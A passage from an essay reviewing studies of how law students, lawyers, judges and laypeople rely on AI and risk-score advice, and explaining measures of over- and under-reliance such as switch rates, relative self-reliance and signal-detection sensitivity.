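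A comparison group that revised without AI would have settled much of this, but both groups used Gemini. The researchers could still have each original memo graded twice, using one grade to sort the memos into strong and weak and the other as the baseline for measuring change. They could also check whether the spread of grades narrowed. Regression to the mean leaves the spread about the same if grading is equally noisy both times, because some middling memos move outwards while the extreme ones move in. Midwest Frontier AI says that revision left the ranking of the students unchanged but made them more average. If the whole distribution of grades narrowed, regression alone cannot explain the change.

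Schwarcz's explanation, which he calls speculation, is that the students were tired after nearly three hours, had 20 minutes left, and accepted changes that made careful wording vaguer or more repetitive. He adds that people read their own writing with the intended meaning in mind and so overlook ambiguity. If he is right, this is a subtle form of over-reliance, in which lawyers do the thinking themselves and then accept a revision that undoes some of it.

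Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports the researchers' recommendation that lawyers limit AI use when they are tired or facing a tight deadline. The trial did not vary tiredness or the time allowed for revision, so it does not show whether rested students with more time would have done better. The advice is sensible, but it rests mainly on Schwarcz's account of what probably happened.

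### What the earlier trials measured

An earlier study, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), compared law students' exam results with and without GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. GPT-4 raised scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. Students at the bottom of the class scored higher with GPT-4, while those at the top scored lower. Here too, some of the difference could be regression to the mean, depending on how the researchers measured students' starting ability.

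*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) then reported the first randomised trial of AI help with realistic legal tasks. According to The Hindu, 60 Minnesota students trained on GPT-4 for several hours and then drafted a complaint, a contract, a section of an employee handbook and a client memo, two with GPT-4 and two without. Graders marked the work without knowing who had used AI. GPT-4 improved quality by a statistically significant amount only on the contract. Students worked faster with GPT-4 on every task and spent 32% less time on the complaint.

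These results are mainly of historical interest, because the tools have changed so much. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer ones: o1-preview, an early OpenAI "reasoning" model that works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a vLex research tool that uses retrieval-augmented generation, as the Westlaw and Lexis assistants do. In the trial, 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota completed six tasks that the researchers had developed with practising lawyers (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). The students produced deeper analysis with o1-preview, and those using Vincent AI did not introduce more hallucinations into their work. Schwarcz said in the podcast interview that these newer tools helped strong students as well as weak ones.

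If he is right, the pattern in the GPT-4 studies may have been largely due to model quality, since a mediocre assistant can add little to an excellent student's work. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is more capable than either tool in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, and strong memos still got worse. Unless regression to the mean explains the decline, this suggests that revision itself can make strong memos worse. A good memo already contains most of what the AI could contribute, and each change the AI makes could damage a part that was already sound.

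### Better work without better thinking

In all these trials, the main outcome was the quality of the finished work, which is poor evidence of how critically somebody thought about an AI's answer. If Gemini's synthesis of the rule is correct, a student who accepts it unread could even get a higher grade than one who checks each step, because checking leaves less time to polish the prose.

This follows from the design, because nobody planted errors in Gemini's answers. When the output is mostly right, students have few chances to over-rely on it. They have more chances to under-rely on it by discarding correct parts, but a grade for the whole memo does not show whether they did that either.

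*AI-Powered Lawyering* counts the hallucinations in students' submitted work, which comes closer to measuring critical thinking because these are hallucinations the students failed to remove. But the count depends on the quality of the tool as well as the care of the student.

Students using Vincent AI might submit few hallucinations because the tool produces few or because the students catch them. Researchers would have to save the AI's original answers and compare them with what students kept to tell these explanations apart.

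The Minnesota result still matters because clients and courts care about the quality of legal work, and a lawyer who understands a rule with AI's help may argue it better in court. The trial is good evidence that early AI use, with instructions to check, need not make law students less able to write the next memo. It does not show how they would respond if Gemini misstated the rule.

### People who follow wrong answers

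To test whether people accept wrong answers from an AI, researchers have to control when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with 1,372 people and nearly 9,600 trials, though the tasks did not involve law.

The theory of cognitive surrender adds a "System 3", reasoning done outside the brain by AI, to psychology's familiar distinction between fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). In Wharton Executive Education's (2026) summary of the theory, System 3 now shapes decisions as much as the other two. Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. The concept overlaps with automation bias but emphasises how little thinking the person does.

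Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but the right answer is five. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which had randomly assigned hidden instructions to give either the right answer or a wrong one.

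Participants consulted the AI assistant on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The 15-point drop understates how readily people followed bad advice, because it includes those who never consulted the assistant and those who would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. If we assume that 45% of people would have answered correctly on their own, a 15-point drop means that wrong advice led a third of that group to a wrong answer. People who used the assistant were also more confident, even after its advice had misled them.

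Two further experiments tried to change this behaviour. One added time pressure, which made people less accurate overall, though an accurate assistant made up for some of the loss. The other paid people for each correct answer and gave them feedback, which improved performance. Wrong advice still lowered accuracy in both. People who trusted AI more surrendered more often, as did those who scored lower on fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems) or on enjoyment of effortful thinking.

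"Surrender" may be too harsh a word for some of this. If the effects in the first experiment stayed the same however often the assistant was wrong, and it was wrong a fraction *p* of the time, the average effect on accuracy in percentage points would be

25 × (1 − *p*) − 15 × *p* = 25 − 40*p*.

Uncritical use of the assistant has a net benefit unless the assistant is wrong more than 62.5% of the time. People who had found chatbots useful before had reason to follow this one, and nobody told them that the researchers had rigged it. The threshold is lower for a lawyer, because citing an invented case does more harm than an ordinary mistake. If each error caused by the assistant did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, uncritical use would do more harm than good once the assistant was wrong more than about 14% of the time.

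The participants were laypeople solving short puzzles with little at stake. Lawyers have training and a professional duty to check, and they can easily open the cited case. Schwarcz argues that lawyers are well prepared for AI because they learn to ask follow-up questions and probe for ambiguity. He expects senior lawyers to do better than juniors for the same reason, but he has not tested this because paying 100 lawyers for three hours would cost too much.

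Lawyers might also do worse than people solving puzzles, for two reasons. First, checking whether a memo is complete may take hours of research, far longer than the simple arithmetic needed to check the answer about the bat and ball. Second, a lawyer may wait months for a judge to notice an error, or never hear about it, while participants in the third experiment got immediate feedback. Payment and feedback together did not eliminate the effect in laypeople, so fear of sanctions may not eliminate it in lawyers. Measuring how often lawyers follow wrong advice requires experiments with lawyers.

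### Judges who overrule the score

By contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of the risk scores that judges see when they decide on bail, sentencing or parole. They conclude that the scores have had at most modest effects on decisions and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk assessment to help judges identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often overruled it. A defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted when judges would be more lenient than the tool recommended, while Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences than the recommendation implied. The tool's influence declined over the years, which suggests that judges were not gradually handing their decisions over to it. Possible explanations include judges losing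 faith in the tool and courts no longer promoting it.

Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the recommendations, fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher. By the legislature's standards, this would have been a better outcome. They had to assume that people who were imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. Judges may have imprisoned some of them for reasons the score did not capture, in which case the estimate is too optimistic.

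The study with the strongest design took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomised whether judges received the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from nine facts about a defendant. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but the rates at which they were too harsh or too lenient did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. The researchers measured these errors by whether defendants reoffended.

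A 70% agreement rate can overstate deference because it includes every case in which the judge would have made the same decision without the score. If judges who never saw the score would have agreed with it 65% of the time, showing it to judges raised agreement by only five percentage points. The lack of a difference in errors is also ambiguous. Judges may have ignored the score, or they may have followed it in some cases where it helped and others where it did harm, with the two effects cancelling out.

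The trial also had limited precision. It covered 1,891 cases, and the main outcomes occurred in about 30% of them. If the cases were independent and split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error for the difference between groups in such an outcome would be about four percentage points. This is precise enough to rule out a transformation of the courts, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say, but the trial could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

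Effects vary more across the wider literature. A meta-analysis of 22 observational studies found that risk assessment reduced the odds of incarceration by 37%. If half of defendants had previously gone to jail, the share would fall to about 39%, a substantial drop. But the reviewers judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias, so the finding deserves less weight than the Wisconsin trial.

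Whether judges were right to overrule the scores depends on how accurate the scores were. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial instruments with AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to miss court or offend than to one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A judge who never disagreed with a tool of this quality would be over-relying on it. An analysis of the Wisconsin data found that the assessment alone made more errors than judges deciding without it, and recommended cash bail when it was not needed.

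In other places, the overrides look more like under-reliance. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang compared 62 judges' decisions with an algorithm's recommendations and found that only some of the judges improved on the algorithm by overriding it. These judges were less likely to release people facing violent charges against an adult or with other aggravating circumstances. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, even though such an address is a weak predictor of pretrial misconduct.

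Because of these differences between judges, a modest average effect cannot rule out over-reliance. If a judge follows a wrong score in one case and rejects a correct one in the next, the average may barely change even though both decisions were mistakes. The studies better support Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's claim that there is no sign of judges routinely treating the scores as a substitute for thinking. They also note that almost all of this research comes from the United States and covers only a few tools.

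### Does an argument invite more deference than a number?

The difference between Shaw and Nave's participants and the judges may be due as much to the form of the advice as to professional training. Laypeople do not defer much to risk scores either. In an experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

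Judges can easily set aside a risk score. Ignoring it takes no extra work, because they have to make and explain a decision either way. The score also covers only one of several considerations, so a judge can accept that a defendant is likely to reoffend and still choose a short sentence because the crime was minor.

With a written draft, the balance of effort is reversed. The lawyer can keep the draft by doing nothing, but rejecting it means doing the research and writing that the AI had seemed to finish. A draft also includes reasons, which make it easier to test than a number because a lawyer can look up an authority or notice that a conclusion does not follow. But those reasons also give a hurried reader something to agree with and a ready-made answer for anyone who asks why.

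On this view, lawyers would defer more to a brief drafted by AI than judges do to a score. The existing studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. Shaw and Nave's participants chose to ask for help, while judges received a score as part of the procedure. Participants in the 7% experiment committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it. The puzzles had one correct answer that participants could have worked out, but nobody can be certain whether a particular defendant will reoffend.

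For a fair comparison, researchers would give judges the same recommendations about the same defendants, showing some judges a number and others a written argument. They would need to include some wrong recommendations and also count how often judges rejected correct ones. If the written arguments persuaded judges only when the recommendations were right, they would be helping judges think, but if they were equally persuasive when the recommendations were wrong, judges would be responding to the prose.

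Until somebody runs such an experiment, the findings on risk scores offer little reassurance about chatbots. They show that professionals can work with automated advice for years without deferring to it, but the judges learned to disregard a tool that was often wrong and saved them no work. A chatbot that produces a decent draft in a minute does save work, and it is not often wrong.

### Losing skills over years

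The Minnesota trial lasted about three hours, so it can show whether using AI makes a student perform worse soon afterwards, but not how years of daily use affect a lawyer. Schwarcz said in the podcast interview that there are still no data on long-term skills, and he considers this the biggest risk. According to Midwest Frontier AI, the paper warns that lawyers who delegate too much may lose, or never develop, the ability "to sit with a hard question".

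An experienced litigator who relies on AI instead of reading cases closely may lose that skill, though she could perhaps recover it with practice. A new lawyer who has never had to find the weak point in an argument without help may never acquire that skill, and may not notice that it is missing. Schwarcz predicts that senior lawyers face less risk because their skills are already well established. This is plausible, but no trial has followed lawyers long enough to test it.

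Short-term results could be misleading. A student who gets a clear synthesis from Gemini may understand that rule better and write a better memo the same afternoon. Working out a rule from five untidy sources is itself a skill, though, and the comparison group got more practice at it. One exercise will make little difference, but hundreds might. AI could improve immediate understanding while gradually weakening this skill, and a trial that measured only understanding would not detect the loss.

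Surveys and interviews can record whether lawyers feel less sharp, or whether partners think their new associates are weaker than earlier ones. These reports are useful as warnings, but lawyers who always work with AI seldom find out how well they would do without it, and experienced professionals tend to complain about younger colleagues regardless of the technology in use. Firms have also changed their hiring and training, so a real decline among associates might have causes other than AI.

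Better evidence would come from testing the same lawyers without AI at regular intervals, starting before they use it heavily. A firm could introduce a tool in randomly chosen offices a year before the others, and compare how well associates in the two groups analyse an unfamiliar problem unaided. The tests would have to include finding missing authorities and spotting errors in a colleague's draft, since lawyers need those skills to supervise AI.

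Without waiting for such a study, Schwarcz has banned AI in his first-year classes and gives closed-book exams on which students cannot use it. He favours teaching them to work with AI in their second and third years. He thinks students need to learn how to question arguments in general before they can question those produced by AI, but says he has no empirical evidence for this.

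## Measuring reliance from the decisions people make

A grade for a finished memo cannot show what its author would have written without the AI. Experiments on reliance therefore have people answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor design, where the "judge" is whoever makes the decision, not a court judge. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them recorded people's answers before showing them the advice.

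In a legal version, a lawyer might say whether a debtor can still rely on a missed deadline, read an AI tool's answer, and then keep or change her answer. Researchers with an answer key can then tell whether her first answer, the tool's advice and her final answer were each right. Several popular measures omit some of this information.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. It requires neither a first answer nor an answer key, so researchers can calculate it from ordinary court records. But it also counts cases in which the person would have reached the same answer anyway. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who has a default decision in every case and sometimes follows a recommendation instead. If the judge follows the recommendation in a share *r*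 of cases, and the default happens to match it in a share *m* of the rest, then

agreement = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *m*.

For the 70% agreement in the Wisconsin trial that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, an *m* of 65% would make *r* only about 14%.

The switch rate avoids this problem by including only questions on which the person and the AI first disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of those questions on which the person switched to the AI's answer. A switch from wrong to right counts the same as a switch from right to wrong.

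Numerical answers allow a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

Suppose a lawyer values a claim at $200,000, the AI suggests $300,000, and the lawyer settles on $250,000. The weight is 0.5, halfway between ignoring the advice (0) and adopting it fully (1). If the claim turns out to be worth $290,000, the AI helped, and if it is worth $180,000, the AI did harm, but the weight is 0.5 either way. The formula also has no value when the advice equals the first estimate. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would give 2 in this example.)

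### Two measures that use the answer key

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that take account of who was right:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

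A low score on the first measure means under-reliance, and a low score on the second means over-reliance. Both leave out questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because the final answers to those questions cannot show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

Suppose a lawyer answers 40 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 30 of them.

| | AI right (30 questions) | AI wrong (10 questions) |
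|---|---|---|
| Lawyer starts right | 18, keeps all | 6, keeps 3 |
| Lawyer starts wrong | 12, corrects 9 | 4, corrects none |

Her relative AI reliance is 9/12 = 0.75 and her relative self-reliance is 3/6 = 0.50. Her right answers increase from 24 (18 + 6) to 30 (18 + 9 + 3) with the tool, but the AI alone would also have scored 30, and she adopted half of the AI's errors on questions she had initially answered correctly.

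Her final answers match the AI's on 34 of the 40 questions, and she switched to the AI's answer in 12 of the 18 initial disagreements. Other lawyers could have the same agreement and switch rates but do much better or worse. In the following table, lawyer A is the one in the example, and all four lawyers start from the same first answers.

| Lawyer | Errors corrected (of 12) | Right answers kept (of 6) | Agreement | Switch rate | Final score (of 40) |
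|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 85% | 67% | 30 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 85% | 67% | 36 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 85% | 67% | 24 |
| D | 12 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 30 |

Measuring only agreement and switching, we cannot tell lawyer B, who switches only when she should, from lawyer C, who gains nothing from the AI. Lawyer A and lawyer D, who accepts everything the AI suggests, are also indistinguishable by final score.

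Published figures for "over-reliance" also need careful reading, because researchers divide by different totals. Lawyer A ended up accepting 7 of the AI's 10 wrong answers, or 70%. By Schemmer and colleagues' measure, she over-relied in 3 of 6 cases, or 50%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 3 cases by all 18 initial disagreements, which gives 17%.

The two measures also miss errors that the lawyer and the AI share. The example has four of these. In practice there could be many, since a lawyer who already believes that bankruptcy deadlines are jurisdictional will have no reason to question an AI answer that makes the same mistake.

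### What a good score looks like

A perfect lawyer would score 1 on both measures, but Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will. Some AI errors follow a pattern that people can learn to spot, while others are random. If lawyer A could not tell which of the AI's answers were wrong, she would do best to accept them all, because the AI is right 75% of the time and she is right 60%. Her relative self-reliance would then be zero, but it would be hard to call that a failure of judgement.

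*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with the best possible results from combining their own first predictions with the AI's. This standard is too low for lawyers, who can usually gather more information by opening the cited case. But the comparison is still useful where checking is impractical, as with a risk score.

The benefit of relying on an AI also depends on how accurate the AI is. Lawyer A's accuracy changes by

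0.4 × *p* × 0.75 − 0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 0.5,

where *p* is the share of questions the AI gets right, 0.4 is the share she first gets wrong and 0.6 the share she first gets right. At *p* = 0.75 she gains 15 percentage points, or 6 questions in 40. At *p* = 0.5 she gains nothing. This assumes that she treats the worse tool in the same way and that her errors are independent of its errors. A firm could therefore see the benefit of a tool disappear when it moves to an unfamiliar area of law, even if its lawyers were exactly as careful as before.

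### People who rarely change their minds

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI judged 86% of reviews correctly overall, but the researchers chose 16 test reviews on which it was right half the time. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had a relative AI reliance of 30% and a relative self-reliance of 72%. A second group also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the verdict. This group's relative AI reliance was 39%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and its relative self-reliance was 69%, about the same as the first group's.

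The first group changed their answers about equally often whether the AI's advice was good or bad. They abandoned 28% of their right answers when the AI was wrong and 30% of their wrong answers when it was right. Their high self-reliance, keeping 72% of right answers, therefore mostly reflects reluctance to change, although the paper interprets it as a sign that they could tell when the advice was wrong. A quick check is to add the share of right answers kept to the share of wrong answers abandoned. Someone who switches at random scores about 1, however often they switch. The first group scored 1.01, the group with highlighted words 1.08 and lawyer A 1.25.

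*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reluctance in ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by people including dermatologists looking for skin cancer and laypeople predicting rearrest. When the AI disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time. Under-reliance did more damage than over-reliance because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

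Shaw and Nave's participants readily followed a chatbot's wrong answers. They could consult it without first committing to an answer of their own, which may explain the difference.

### Planting errors in a draft

A brief contains dozens of claims, and asking a lawyer for a first answer on each would be impractical. Researchers can instead plant errors in the brief and ask the lawyer to flag whatever is wrong. Suppose a brief has 40 citations, of which 10 are false, and the lawyer flags 7 of the false ones and 3 of the 30 true ones. The lawyer has caught 70% of the false citations and wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. Researchers need both rates, because a lawyer who flagged every citation would catch all the false ones.

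Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each citation arouses some suspicion in the reader, that false citations arouse more on average, and that the reader flags a citation when suspicion exceeds a personal threshold. Suspicion levels for true and false citations form two overlapping bell curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, *d′*, as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, describes where the threshold lies.

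To calculate them, researchers convert each rate into a *z* value, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area below it. For this lawyer,

*d′* = *z*(0.7) − *z*(0.1) = 0.524 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.81

*c* = −½ × [*z*(0.7) + *z*(0.1)] = −½ × (0.524 − 1.282) ≈ 0.38.

Her *d′* of 1.81 means that if she saw a true and a false citation side by side, she would pick out the false one about nine times in ten. A *d′* of zero would mean that she could not tell them apart. Her criterion is positive, which means that she needs a good deal of suspicion before she flags a citation, and that she misses false citations at a higher rate than she wrongly flags true ones. At a criterion of zero, the two rates would be equal.

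A second lawyer might flag 9 of the 10 false citations and 9 of the 30 true ones. His *d′* is also 1.81, but his criterion is −0.38, so he tells true citations from false ones as well as the first lawyer does but flags more readily. He looks worse on plain accuracy because he judges 30 citations correctly and she judges 34. He may still be the better reviewer for a court filing, because a flagged true citation takes only a few minutes to look up, while a missed false one could lead to sanctions. But if he deletes whatever he flags without checking it, his nine false alarms become under-reliance and the brief loses nine sound authorities.

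*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the way an AI system presents its advice can change how much evidence people require before they decide, and that accuracy and agreement rates do not reveal this change. For example, a new review screen might make a firm's lawyers quicker to accept whatever the system advises, even if their accuracy stays the same.

The sign of *c* depends on what researchers count as a hit. Berger and colleagues count following correct advice as a hit, so a positive *c* means that people tend to reject the AI's advice. In the planted-error test, a hit is catching an error, so a positive *c* means that the lawyer tends to accept the AI's work.

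What *d′* measures also depends on whether the lawyer is allowed to search a database. If she is not, it measures how well she spots suspicious text. When searching is allowed, a low score mainly shows that she did not search, because almost anyone can identify an invented case by looking it up. Allowing searches is closer to practice, but signal detection theory treats suspicion as a matter of degree, which fits a test without searches better.

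### How much ten errors can tell you

Ten planted errors are too few to judge an individual lawyer. If a lawyer catches 7 of the 10, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. Even if we treat the 10% false-alarm rate as exact, *d′* could be from about 1.0 to 2.5. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus ten percentage points would take about 80 false citations, which is more than most lawyers would be willing to check. Testing fifty lawyers with ten errors each would give a fair estimate for the group, but would not show which of them are careful.

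Small tests also produce perfect scores, which leave *d′* without a finite value because *z*(1) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of items. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), an experiment on whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this correction. With it, a lawyer who catches all ten errors has a hit rate of 10.5/11, or about 95%. The correction lowers the first lawyer's *d′* from 1.81 to 1.68, so results with and without it are not directly comparable.

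A quarter of the citations in this test are false, far more than a lawyer normally sees. People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare, so the test probably overstates how many false citations the same lawyer would catch at work. A realistic test would have to be much longer. If 2% of the citations were false, it would need 500 citations to include ten false ones.

Which lawyer is the better reviewer also depends on how rare false citations are. In the test, the second lawyer catches two more false citations than the first and raises six more false alarms, so he is the better choice if missing a false citation is more than three times as harmful as a needless look-up. With 1,000 citations of which 20 are false, at the same rates, he would catch four more false citations and raise 196 more false alarms, so he would be the better choice only if a miss were more than 49 times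 as harmful. That is plausible for an invented case in a filed brief, but much less plausible for a wrong page number.

### A test with law students

I found no study that calculates relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance or *d′* for practising lawyers. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used laypeople or online workers, and none lists lawyers among its participants.

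The closest study, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), recruited 66 law students to review debt collection cases from the Los Angeles Superior Court. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant has not responded, so court staff have to find defects that the defendant would otherwise have raised. The students decided whether each case met seven requirements, such as proof that the debt was recent enough to sue on. After 80 minutes of training, they reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

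The researchers randomly assigned half of the evaluations to students who had an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. For each requirement, the assistant recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quoted the passages it relied on. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 26% less time.

Worledge and colleagues do not report *d′*, but they publish the rates needed to calculate it. For minor defects, which the plaintiff could fix by amending the complaint, unaided students rejected 86% of the defective cases and accepted 69% of the sound ones. Students with the assistant rejected 89% and accepted 82%. From these rates, sensitivity (*d′*) is about 1.6 without the assistant and 2.1 with it, and the criterion is −0.29 without it and −0.16 with it. Both groups were inclined to reject, and the assistant helped mainly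 by leading students to reject fewer sound cases.

That sensitivity measures the student and the assistant together, so it does not show how well students caught the assistant's mistakes. To find out, the researchers compared the two groups on the requirements the assistant got wrong. Aided students overruled most of the wrong recommendations, but unaided students tended to get slightly more of the same items right. The gap is an estimate of how often the assistant led students into errors they would otherwise have avoided. It is based on a handful of cases for each requirement. Because aided students gave no answer before seeing the recommendation, it also cannot show whether a particular student changed her mind or would have made the same mistake alone.

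When the ten minutes ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. Running out of time therefore looks the same in the data as accepting a case, and this may have affected the slower, unaided group more.

### When lawyers disagree about the right answer

Every measure so far scores decisions against a reference answer, or ground truth. This answer is easy to establish when the question is whether a citation was invented, but harder for most other legal questions. Williams points out that the correct answer can depend on jurisdiction, existing doctrine and the client's goals, and suggests that evaluations allow for more than one set of reference answers. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have developed reliance measures mostly for tasks with fixed answers, while the output of generative AI often has none.

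Worledge and colleagues chose a task with unusually firm answers, since most of the requirements involve finding a date, an address or a sum in the file. Even so, their annotators did not always agree. On whether the evidence supported the balance of the debt, they agreed 92% of the time, which sounds high. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.50:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

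These two figures imply that two annotators would agree by chance about 84% of the time. Nearly all cases met the requirement, so two people who ticked "satisfied" almost every time would usually agree. The researchers therefore had three people annotate each case independently and took the majority view.

A few mistakes in the answer key can change the reliance measures substantially, because each measure depends on a small subset of the questions. Suppose the key is wrong about one of the three questions on which lawyer A gave up an answer the key marks as right, and the AI's answer was correct. She was then right to follow the AI. Her relative self-reliance rises from 3/6 to 3/5, and her relative AI reliance from 9/12 to 10/13. Correcting one question out of 40 therefore moves the first figure by ten percentage points. The government tables in the unemployment insurance benchmark contained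 far more mistakes than that.

When experts disagree on a question, researchers can score the same decisions against each defensible answer key and report the range. This is better than leaving the question out, because only the clearest questions would remain, and lawyers probably notice wrong answers to those most easily. If lawyers appear to over-rely on the AI under one key but not another, the difference comes from a disagreement about the law that the experiment cannot resolve.

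### Serious errors and missing ones

A catch rate counts every error equally. Worledge and colleagues separated defects that should have prevented judgment altogether from those that should have reduced the amount and those that an amendment could fix. Unaided students caught 8 of the 11 defects in the most serious group, and aided students caught 9. Of the 18 defects that affected the amount, unaided students caught 11 and aided students caught 17. Aided students therefore did substantially better on defects that affected the amount but caught only one more of the most serious defects, a difference that a single score for all defects would have hidden.

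A planted-error test for lawyers should likewise distinguish between invented cases, real cases cited for something they do not hold, and real cases that a later court has overruled. A lawyer who catches every invented case and no overruled ones could get the same overall score as one who catches half of each. The test should include enough errors of each type to report a separate score for each, which makes it even longer.

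Omissions are harder to score this way. If researchers remove *Kontrick* from the answer about bankruptcy deadlines, the lawyer has nothing on the page to flag. Researchers also have no natural false-alarm rate, because they cannot count all the authorities that an answer rightly leaves out. One solution is to score whole answers. Researchers could show a lawyer 20 complete answers and 20 with a controlling authority removed, ask each time whether something important is missing, and calculate *d′* in the usual way. They should also ask the lawyer to name the missing authority, since a vague feeling that an answer is incomplete would not help a client.

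The two-answer design can also show when an omission spreads from the tool to the lawyer, as when her first answer relies on *Kontrick*, the AI's answer leaves it out, and her final answer drops it too. This would detect only omissions of authorities she already knew, so researchers would need a separate test of whether she looks for ones she doesn't know.

### The first answer changes the second

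Asking people for a first answer also changes the behaviour being studied. Someone who has committed to an answer has already thought about the problem and may be reluctant to back down, which is why designers also use the step as an intervention. In practice, lawyers often start from the AI's draft and have no view of their own to defend, so experiments that ask for a first answer could underestimate how often lawyers accept wrong output and overestimate how often they reject correct output.

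Researchers can test whether answering first changes how much lawyers rely on the AI by randomly assigning some to answer before they see its advice and others to see it immediately. If the second group gives the AI's wrong answers more often, the difference measures how much answering first reduced those errors. An unaided group, like the one in the default judgment study, would show how many of the same errors lawyers make without AI. With both comparisons, researchers could estimate over-reliance for the group as a whole without asking everyone to answer first.

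In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use AI to check factual claims. In early trials, they asked participants whether each claim was true, and participants read the source documents and largely ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the task, giving participants five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. They ran the main experiment with 208 online workers.

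That choice resembles a lawyer's decision to put an AI answer in a brief or keep researching. A lawyer who uses a wrong prediction is still clearly relying too much on the AI. But a lawyer who keeps researching when the AI is right has not rejected its answer, and may only be reading the cited case as the court requires. To tell sensible checking from needless distrust, researchers would have to record what the lawyer looked up and whether it could have changed her mind.

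## Measuring the thinking behind the decision

A lawyer can make the right decision about an AI answer without any critical thinking. If a tool answers 19 of 20 questions correctly, a lawyer who accepts every answer unread scores 95%. A colleague who researches every question, catches the tool's one error but rejects two of its correct answers scores 90%. She thought hard about those two answers but may have made a research mistake, such as relying on an older case without noticing that a later court had overruled it.

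Leaving an AI draft unchanged does not prove a lack of thought either. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* that people who reuse AI output unedited may have judged it carefully and decided that it needed no changes. However, accepting a correct but mediocre answer because it is good enough may show a lack of critical thinking, even though it does not count as over-reliance. For example, a lawyer might file an AI-generated argument that is sound but only the third best available, without looking for a better one.

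Researchers have four main ways to measure the thinking itself, and these differ in reliability. Reliability is how consistent the results are when the same person retakes the test or a second grader marks the same work, so even a reliable method can measure the wrong thing.

| Measure | What it records | Reliability | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning test | Answers to short logic questions | Doubtful among trainee barristers | Whether people check the facts they are given |
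| Self-report | What people say they do | Moderate over two weeks | Habits that people misremember or never notice |
| Process records | What people open, look at, edit, say or write | Logs are exact, but their meaning is open to dispute | Thinking that leaves no trace |
| Fitted model | Patterns across many decisions | Depends on the number of questions | Why somebody ignored the evidence |

### General reasoning tests

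The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal is a multiple-choice test that a number of law firms use to select trainees, according to Legal Cheek's *The wretched Watson Glaser test*, a student's complaint about it. It covers five abilities that the University of Cambridge lists:

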